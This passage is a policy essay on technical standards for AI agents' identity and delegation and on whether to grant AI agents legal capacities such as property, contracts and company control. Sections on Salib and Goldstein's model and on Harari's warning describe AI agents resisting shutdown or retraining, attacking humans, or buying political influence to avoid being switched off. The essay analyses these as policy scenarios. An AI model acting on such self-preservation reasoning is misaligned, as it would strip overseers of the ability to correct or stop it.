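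*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, makes the broader proposal that each running copy of an AI system have an identifier linked to information such as its safety certificates and whom to contact to shut it down. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and colleagues, adds shared systems for reporting incidents and reversing agents' actions. If the railway let people cancel an agent's purchase within an hour, Maria could get her money back without proving whose fault it was.

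### Work at standards bodies and payment networks

No official standard yet covers every step of a ticket purchase by an AI agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. The same month, its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how organisations should identify and authorise agents. NIST's standards are mostly voluntary, though federal agencies and their suppliers often follow them.

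The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic standards, maintains OAuth. One of its working groups, WIMSE, studies how programs running in different systems prove their identity to each other, and another is developing signatures that would let websites recognise automated visitors. MCP already uses a draft of the next version of OAuth, and developers download MCP's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project. The final OAuth standard will therefore either have to work with software that many people already use or break it.

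The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) completed a new version of its standard for verifiable credentials, which are signed digital statements that a person could use to prove their age or their right to a student fare, in May 2025. A W3C community group is working on agent protocols, but community groups can't issue official W3C standards.

Payment networks have moved faster than official standards bodies because they already decide which purchases go through. In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay, which uses card tokens tied to a particular agent. That October, Visa published a protocol in which approved agents sign their requests so that shops can tell them from malicious bots. Google's Agent Payments Protocol lets a user sign either an exact purchase or the conditions for a later one. Visa and American Express have joined the Agentic AI Foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). If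 official standards are slow to arrive, these companies' rules may become the default for agents that spend money.

### Choices that are likely to last

Some details of these protocols, such as the names of message fields, are easy to change. The choices below would be harder to reverse because people will build their businesses around them. The last column gives a rough judgement of what would be useful now without deciding too much.

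| Choice | Position in late 2026 | Why it could last | A modest early step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must every agent trace to a responsible person or company? | No, and authorisation is optional in MCP | Businesses will depend on anonymous agents | Require it for payments and contracts only |
| Can people withdraw an agent's authority? | Sometimes, but many servers accept long-lived keys | It works well only if nearly every seller checks | Make short-lived tokens the default |
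| Can users change provider? | Tools often work with several assistants, but histories and permissions are hard to move | Users lose more the longer they stay | Agree on a common export format |
| Who runs the registries of agents? | A2A has no standard registry | Sellers may refuse unlisted agents | Allow several registries, with a right of appeal |

Requiring every agent to be traceable would go too far, because an agent that reads public timetables can do little harm. For agents that make purchases, traceability may not be enough. If 10,000 agents trace to a company with no staff and one euro in the bank, a victim knows whom to sue but won't recover anything. Whoever is liable for such agents therefore also needs money or insurance to cover claims.

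If Maria changed provider, her new assistant could connect to the same railway server. But it wouldn't know that she gets sick in backward-facing seats, and she would have to approve every permission again. The Model Context Protocol's March 2026 roadmap listed moving configurations between systems, along with audit trails, among the problems companies were running into.

Choices about technical standards for AI agents matter for structural risk mostly because they affect whether people can see what agents are doing and stop them. They don't ensure that institutions still need people. A welfare ministry can replace its caseworkers with fully traceable agents, and good standards would make that cheaper. If so, rules requiring the ministry to keep human staff become more urgent as standards improve.

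The rules for delegation are not yet settled. The Model Context Protocol's roadmap, updated on 16 November, targets 30 March 2027 for the next version and makes agent identity a priority. Changes for that version must be complete by about mid-January, and the group responsible for agent identity was still forming in November. The rest of the work on agent identity will probably go into the September 2027 version, and planning for it begins in late January. Anyone who wants narrow, revocable delegation to be the default could join the agent identity group now, while most agents still rely on improvised methods.

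### What happened with internet standards

The early internet had a few hundred computers, so its operators could require them all to switch to the TCP/IP protocols on 1 January 1983. Changes that basic have been much harder since. TCP/IP allowed about 4.3 billion addresses, and in 1995 engineers published a replacement, IPv6, that allowed far more. Thirty years later, only about half of Google's users were reaching it over IPv6. The two versions can't communicate directly, so the first networks to adopt IPv6 had to keep running the old version too and gained little.

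Security was also difficult to add later. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which dates from 1989, to announce which addresses they can reach, and originally nobody could check these announcements. In February 2008 a Pakistani company trying to block YouTube within Pakistan announced a false route to it, and much of the world lost access for about two hours. Engineers then developed a way for address holders to sign statements of which network may announce their addresses, but these statements didn't cover half of the routes for the older type of internet address (IPv4) until 2024. The domain name system, which turns website names into addresses, dates from 1983 and also began without signatures. The IETF published a way to add them in 1997, but most .com names still don't use it.

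Website encryption spread much faster. The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections rose from about 40% in 2015 to around 80% by 2020, after free certificates became available and browsers began warning people about unencrypted sites. A website could protect its visitors without waiting for other sites, because browsers already supported encryption.

That difference suggests which parts of an agent standard need early attention. A railway and an assistant's developer can add a new message type whenever they both want it. Checking whether authority has been withdrawn is more like BGP security. If 90 of 100 sellers check whether Maria has cancelled a stolen token, the thief can still use it at the other ten. Requiring this check while there are few sellers is easier than persuading the last ten later.

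But a good rule in a standard achieves little if companies lose money by following it. Netscape introduced cookies in 1994 so that websites could remember their visitors, and advertisers soon used them to follow people from site to site. In 1997 an IETF standard barred browsers from allowing this by default, but the two leading browser makers ignored it. Apple and Mozilla later blocked most tracking cookies. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, promised in 2020 to remove them from Chrome and abandoned the plan a few years later. British competition officials had also worried that removing them would strengthen Google against other advertising companies. Users who cared about tracking could at least choose another browser. Maria would need a similar choice of assistants, including some from companies that don't profit from knowing what she buys.

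### Whether it is too early

An early standard can preserve a bad design. Until July 2026, an MCP client had to open a session with a server before it could call a tool, which made large services harder to run. The maintainers then removed sessions in what they called a clean break (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a law had required the November 2025 version, companies might have had to keep using sessions. The first stable version of A2A also broke programs written for the previous version.

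The history of TCP/IP also supports this objection. In the 1980s many governments preferred OSI, a rival set of protocols that international committees were designing. From 1990 the US government required its agencies to ask for OSI when they bought new networks. But TCP/IP already worked and came free with a popular operating system, so agencies continued to use it, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. Buyers' commitments can fund a tool that nobody has built yet, but the OSI case suggests they may not be enough to replace a working tool that buyers already have.

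A government can avoid much of this problem if it requires a result and lets engineers choose the protocol. For example, it could require that a seller stop accepting an agent's token within an hour of the user cancelling it. MCP could then change completely without anyone amending the law. The government should first check that at least two independent systems can meet the requirement, since OSI's main weakness was that it was still unfinished when governments chose it.

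*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes a related trade-off for rule-makers. New rules can improve on old ones but add to the confusion, while copying existing rules is simpler but entrenches them. The study distinguishes technical interoperability, where systems can connect, from regulatory interoperability, where different countries' rules are consistent. An AI agent that books tickets across borders needs both. The study's lessons from earlier efforts in nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the web include agreeing early on definitions and measurements while keeping governance adaptable. Google's charitable arm funded the study, and Google would benefit from consistent rules, but this advice fits the internet cases above.

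MCP's maintainers have made the standard easier to change. They now announce a feature's removal at least twelve months in advance. This gives developers time to adapt, but it could also leave an unsafe feature in use for a year.

### Whether translation makes early choices harmless

Early choices matter less if software can translate between standards. A2A already allows something similar, since one agent card can offer both the old and new versions of the protocol and let the client choose. If six agent protocols survived, developers would need 15 translators to connect every pair, but only six if each protocol were translated to and from one shared format. AI can also write such software cheaply. On this view, a poor choice in 2026 would be inconvenient but would not lock developers in.

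This is a good reply to worries about message formats, but a translator can't supply information that nobody recorded. If one protocol carries Maria's €100 limit and the other has no place for it, the translator must either refuse the purchase or drop the limit. It also can't trace an agent to a responsible company if the agent never had to name one.

Translation can also make a poor choice last longer. In the 1990s, engineers let many devices share one internet address by having a router translate between them. This kept the old system working when addresses were running out, and it is one reason networks had so little need to move to IPv6. The workaround was probably worth doing, but a similar one for agents could remove the pressure to fix how they delegate authority.

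### Surveillance and gatekeeping

If people make every purchase, book every appointment and send every letter through agents with traceable identifiers, whoever holds the identity system's records can reconstruct much of their lives. A government could demand those records, or use the system to stop a critic's agents from working.

Good design can reduce this risk. An agent's identifier could work like a car's number plate, which anyone can see but only certain authorities can trace to an owner. A seller can also check whether a credential has been cancelled without telling the issuer about a purchase. Under a W3C standard, the issuer publishes a list covering at least 131,072 credentials, and the seller downloads the whole list, so the issuer can't tell which credential the seller is checking. These measures also depend on the law, because cameras that read number plates have made cars easy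 to track.

Gatekeeping may be harder to prevent. In December 2010, after WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing donations to it, although no court had ordered them to. If the same networks decide which agents shops will accept, they could exclude a rival's assistant, or an unpopular group's, just as quickly. A new company might have to wait months for approval while its larger competitors were already selling.

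Having no identity system wouldn't prevent this. Shops that can't tell honest agents from fraudulent ones would probably block every agent they didn't know, and the assistants they knew would mostly belong to the largest companies. A shared standard could help small companies if they can meet it without anyone's permission. A2A's agent cards come close to this, because anyone with a website can publish one. Payments will still need stricter checks, but a company that fails them should be able to find out why and appeal to someone who doesn't compete with it.

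## Giving AI agents legal capacities

An AI agent can't compensate people for its mistakes, because it owns nothing and nobody can sue it. A legislature could change that by giving AI agents legal capacities, which are powers to do particular kinds of legal acts in their own name. Some governments are considering this and others have banned it, and either decision could be hard to reverse.

### Seven capacities

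The law already gives different holders different combinations of capacities, so the answer to the common question of whether an AI could be "a legal person" doesn't have to be yes or no.

| Capacity | What it would let an AI agent do | Someone who has a different mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Owning property | Keep what it earns | A newborn can own a house but can't sell it |
| Contracting | Rent servers in its own name | A company can sign contracts but can't vote |
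| Being sued | Pay damages from its own account | A claimant can sue a ship, but a ship can't own anything |
| Suing | Collect a debt | New Zealand's Whanganui River can sue through human guardians but can't hold office |
| Holding office | Serve as a company director | A British company can be a director of another company but can't vote in elections |
| Speaking | Publish and pay for political messages | A tourist in the United States can criticise the government but can't vote there |
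| Voting | Help choose a government | A bankrupt citizen can vote but often can't be a company director |

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) recommend setting aside what an AI really is and asking which rights and duties it would be useful to give a particular system. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which builds such systems. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the agent harms someone, the victim has nobody to sue. Maritime courts faced a similar problem with ships whose owners were abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so they let claimants sue the ship itself, which a court could seize and sell. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an agent's money or software.

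Seizing the money seems more practical than seizing the agent because an agent, unlike a ship, may be in several countries at once, with copies on servers in each.

The law can also impose duties on AI agents without giving them any of these capacities. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers build agents that refuse to break important laws even when users order them to. For example, the welfare ministry's agent would refuse to delete the files of claimants who were suing the ministry. If the legislature later repealed the duty, the agent would have no savings to protect or contracts to finish.

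### Statutes, courts and empty companies

The most direct way to grant a legal capacity is to pass a statute, but judges can sometimes grant one too. In March 2017, for example, an Indian state court declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons.

The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that existing company law might be enough to let a program own property and sign contracts through a company. The members of a limited liability company (LLC) can write most of its rules. In Bayern's scheme, someone founds an LLC with an operating agreement that says the company will do whatever a certain program decides. The founder then puts money into the company and resigns, leaving it with no members. The program isn't a legal person, but it controls a company that can own property, sign contracts and sue. Under a model law that several American states have adopted, an LLC dissolves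 after 90 days without a member. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule, or that two such companies could each become the other's only member.

Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, replied that courts were unlikely to accept this reading, because legislators had not meant to create companies with nobody in them. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a state commission that an AI probably couldn't start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to Government Technology. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, agreed with Bayern but worried that criminals would use such companies and that states competing for company registrations would not stop them.

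The dispute may matter less than it seems, because a founder can get almost the same result by staying on as a member and never overruling the program, and nobody doubts that this is legal.

### The argument that trade would keep the peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the best-developed safety argument for giving AI agents legal capacities. It considers agents with roughly human abilities whose goals differ somewhat from ours. Under current law, such an agent would be its developer's property, and the developer would want to switch it off or retrain it. The agent would therefore have a reason to resist. Because police and governments would side with the developer, it would also have a reason to disable people in general.

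They model this as a game. In each cell, the AI's payoff comes first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects humans to switch it off. (O'Keefe and colleagues rely on design more than on punishment, but their agents would have to be built successfully, and Salib and Goldstein are asking what to do about agents that weren't.)

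A right not to be deleted might change the outcome. Humans would still exploit an AI that didn't resist, but they would treat it better, so the payoffs in the bottom-left cell might become 1,500 / 3,500. The AI would then do better by obeying than by attacking, and humans would do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone. This works only if the two payoffs in that cell add up to more than 4,000, because the AI needs over 1,000 and humans need over 3,000. If an unopposed attack were slightly more destructive, leaving the winner with 3,999, no split would satisfy both. The AI might also expect humans to withdraw the right later, since honouring it costs them money.

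Salib and Goldstein therefore prefer to let AI agents make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. They say these capacities belong together, since a contract is worth little to an agent if the agent's owner can take its earnings. An AI could then trade people a vaccine design for computing time. In the model, each trade brings each side a payoff of only 3, but they can keep trading. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got from an attack.

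This makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. An AI that expects humans to attack still does better by attacking too, which gets it 1,000 instead of nothing. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each side does better by trading only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to stay peaceful. If trade is worth 10,000, about 17% is enough.

In the model, a trade in the distant future is also worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more trades were needed. But with a discount rate of 5% a year, ten trades a year would be worth only 600 in total, however long they continued. The two sides would need about 83 trades a year, or much larger ones, to reach 5,000.

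People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein point out that a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour should pay an accountant $300 to prepare her tax return if it would take her more than 18 minutes, even if she would be faster than the accountant. In the same way, AI systems could hire people even if AI were better at every job. But this reasoning doesn't determine the wage, which could be too low to live on.

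Some evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded with each other. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the two sides had similar abilities and needs, and neither could copy itself as an AI could.

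### Wealth without owners, and companies without people

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require the violent conflict that Salib and Goldstein model. AI agents could come to own most of the economy through peaceful trade. An agent doesn't retire, raise children or die, so it can reinvest nearly everything it earns. Suppose AI agents own 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 10% a year while people's grows by 3%. The agents would own more than people after about 70 years, or after about 30 if their wealth grew by 20% a year. A company can grow this way too, but its profits eventually go to its shareholders. If an agent owned itself, its profits might never reach people except through wages, purchases and taxes. A government that relied on those taxes would have less reason to care about its citizens.

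Wealth can also buy political influence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that an AI-run company facing shutdown might do anything to avoid it. *V Argentině chtějí robotické „ne-lidské“ společnosti*, a column in the Czech newspaper Lidovky.cz, adds that such a company could donate to election campaigns. AI agents with their own money would therefore join the opponents who might block later safeguards.

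Accountability is the more immediate problem. Suppose an AI-run company has $1 million and finds a deal with a 90% chance of earning $2 million and a 10% chance of doing $50 million of damage. The owner can lose only the $1 million, so the deal is worth $1.7 million to them on average, but it costs society $3.2 million on average. The deal would become unattractive to the owner only if the company had more than $18 million to lose. Companies run by people have the same incentive, but their directors can be deterred by the risk of going to prison or losing their careers, which a program doesn't face.

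Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argues that legal status would make AI agents easier to govern. According to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), he told Harari that authorities could monitor, fine or dissolve the agents and seize their assets. This argument is good where an agent would otherwise have no identifiable owner. But where a company already runs the agent, a victim can sue that company, and giving the agent its own legal status could prevent the victim from recovering money from the company.

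### What happened with corporations

Corporations are the best test of whether a limited grant of legal capacities stays limited. In 1816 New Hampshire's legislature tried to take over Dartmouth College by rewriting its charter, the document that made it a corporation. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1819 that the charter was a contract, which the Constitution stops states from impairing. But Justice Joseph Story wrote that a state could keep the power to change a charter if it said so when granting one. States soon did this routinely. It took little effort when they granted a charter, and Dartmouth's case had shown how hard it was to claim the power later.

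Corporations gradually gained further rights. In 1886 the chief justice remarked, before hearing a railway's tax case, that the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection covered corporations. The Court's opinion didn't decide the point, but the official reporter printed the remark and later courts followed it. In 1978 the Court struck down a state ban on corporate spending in referendum campaigns. In *Citizens United* (2010) it ruled that corporations could spend unlimited sums on elections if they acted independently of candidates. Corporations still can't vote, and a 1907 federal law still bars them from giving money directly to federal candidates.

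Both sides can draw on this history. Two centuries after Dartmouth's case, corporations still have only some of the capacities in the table, which supports the view that legislators can grant capacities separately. But judges gave corporations the right to pay for election advertisements long after that case, so a legislature that lets AI agents make contracts can't be sure that courts will stop there. American judges have often justified corporate speech rights by pointing to the people who make up a corporation. They might treat a company with no people differently, but nobody has tested this.

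The early limits on corporations also disappeared. An 1811 New York law let manufacturers incorporate for 20 years with at most $100,000 of capital. States later dropped such limits as they competed for companies' fees. When New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913, many companies moved to Delaware.

### What it takes to withdraw a status

Governments have withdrawn legal status before, and it has been much harder in some cases than in others. The Indian rivers lost theirs within four months. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling in July 2017, after the state government asked who would have to pay if a river flooded and drowned someone. The rivers had no bank accounts or business partners, and few people had come to rely on their new status.

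The Second Bank of the United States was much more powerful, but its charter lasted only 20 years. Congress voted to renew it in 1832, President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal, and the charter ran out in 1836. If the charter had been permanent, Jackson would have needed Congress to repeal it. The bank had wealthy defenders and spent heavily to help them, but because the charter had an expiry date, they had to get a renewal enacted to keep it. Even so, the bank obtained a new charter from Pennsylvania and stayed open until it failed in 1841.

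A company's property and contracts can survive the loss of its legal status. Massachusetts had kept the power to repeal the charter of a freight railway in Boston, and used it in 1872. The Supreme Court upheld the repeal, but said that the company's property and contracts still belonged to its shareholders and creditors. A new company could take over the tracks only by paying for them.

A state that had let AI agents own property would probably face the same difficulties if it tried to end the arrangement. Landlords, suppliers and customers would have unfinished contracts with the agents. The Constitution would require the state to pay for any property it took, so the bill would grow with what the agents had accumulated. Anyone who earned money from the arrangement would oppose ending it. The state would also face a new question about who should receive an agent's remaining property. When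 a company closes, whatever is left goes to its shareholders, but an agent that owned itself would have no shareholders.

### Proposals and bans

In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study whether the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against this in 2018, partly because they thought it would let manufacturers escape liability. The Commission never proposed it, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the people and companies that develop or use AI. The idea was easy to drop because the resolution wasn't binding and nobody had yet gained anything from it.

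The laws passed so far in the United States ban AI personhood. Alexander and Caviola's *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) found that legislators in 12 states had introduced such bills since 2022. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them. Tennessee's passed 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Some sponsors have religious reasons, and others want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents.

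The bans change little for now because AI has no legal rights. They mostly stop judges from recognising any. Alexander and Caviola also point out that these laws don't settle whether an AI can run a company, so they may not prevent the arrangement Bayern described.

Two governments took the opposite approach in 2026. In June, Argentina's President Milei announced a "non-human corporation" that AI agents could own and operate, with human shareholders optional. The draft law seems more modest than the announcement. *Neľudská osoba*, a Slovak blog post by Lopušek, reports that an automated company would still need a human administrator and that directors would remain liable.

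Delaware's proposal is more detailed. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, needs a three-fifths vote in each chamber to pass, and legislators return in January. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) explains that an AI agent would manage an "artificial intelligence company", which could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and would need no directors or employees. A person or another company would supply its capital, and would be liable for its debts only if that funder left it short of capital or used it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking.

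Patibanda-Sanchez says the aim is to define who is liable. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* quotes the law professor David Hoffman, who called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability".

The proposal already has people with a reason to defend it. According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, Patibanda-Sanchez would run the programme, and she presented the plan with the founder of Norm AI, the firm building it. Fasken reports that company fees and taxes bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez has cited the money AI companies could bring in as part of the rationale. If Delaware came to rely on that money, it would find it harder to end the experiment.

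### If a ban turns out to be wrong

None of the American bans has an expiry date or a provision for scientific review, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The article cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25–30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. Systems with inner experience might have interests that matter morally.

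A legislature could repeal a ban on giving AI systems legal capacities without compensating anyone, so in that respect a ban is easier to reverse than a grant. But the AI systems that would gain from repeal couldn't vote or campaign for it, and by then many businesses might depend on running and deleting them freely. Salib and Goldstein point out that industrial mistreatment of animals is still legal and common, although many animals can suffer. Repeal also wouldn't undo any harm already done to AI systems.

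There is also reason to be wary of claims about AI interests. In *AI Consciousness Could Become A Regulatory Moat*, Earle (2026) argues that such claims could benefit the largest AI companies by leading to licences and audits that keep competitors out.

Legislators can decide on each legal capacity or protection separately. Laws against cruelty, for example, protect animals without letting them own property. A state could likewise bar AI agents from owning property or paying for political campaigns and leave the question of their welfare open. Missouri's bill would instead declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes of state law. The Regulatory Review suggests that bans should lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific assessment should trigger a review.

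### Grants that end by themselves

A government that wants to experiment can make it easier to stop by setting the terms before any agent owns anything.

| Design | How it limits the grant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The capacity lapses unless legislators renew it | Contracts and property can outlast it |
| Registration | Officials can suspend one agent without changing the law | Officials may come to depend on the fees |
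| Asset cap | An agent can't save more than a fixed amount | Each copy may claim its own cap |
| Reserved power | Legislators can change the terms later | It doesn't cover property already acquired |

Delaware's draft uses the first two. A committee of officials would decide which companies to admit, each trial would generally last at most 24 months, and the law would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it. The companies would also have to keep detailed logs and stay out of banking. Fasken notes that critics ask what would happen to a company's contracts if the state shut it down, and whether anyone could trust the logs if the agent could alter them.

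An asset cap would directly limit how much wealth AI agents could accumulate, but it has to cover all assets under common control. Otherwise, if each agent could hold $1 million, someone with 1,000 copies could hold $1 billion. To enforce the cap, officials would need a reliable way to identify agents.

An agent's contracts are easier to deal with in advance. The law could name a human trustee who takes over when the agent's registration ends, finishes its contracts, pays its debts and passes on what is left according to a rule fixed at the start. If the agent's property rights were temporary from the start, the state could also better defend itself against a claim that it had taken the agent's property. An agent that expected to lose its savings might spend them or move them abroad first, so the trustee would need to approve large transfers in the final months of registration.

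All these designs weaken Salib and Goldstein's case for peace. In their model, cooperation depends on trade having no fixed end date. If both sides know which trade is the last, each has a reason to attack then, and so a reason to attack just before the other does. An AI agent that could lose everything in month 36 might not see its rights as a reason to cooperate.

For now this conflict is mostly theoretical. Salib and Goldstein themselves classify today's systems as too weak to compete with humanity, so a temporary grant gives up little safety and keeps the decision open. If agents became strong enough for the argument to apply, a legislature would have to decide whether to make a promise it couldn't easily break, and having already watched a few agents trade under a cap would help it decide.

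Maria's assistant doesn't need legal capacities for her to get a refund on a bad ticket. A law could make the company that runs the assistant liable for the assistant's purchases and require the company to carry insurance. The legislature could later repeal that law without having to compensate an AI agent.
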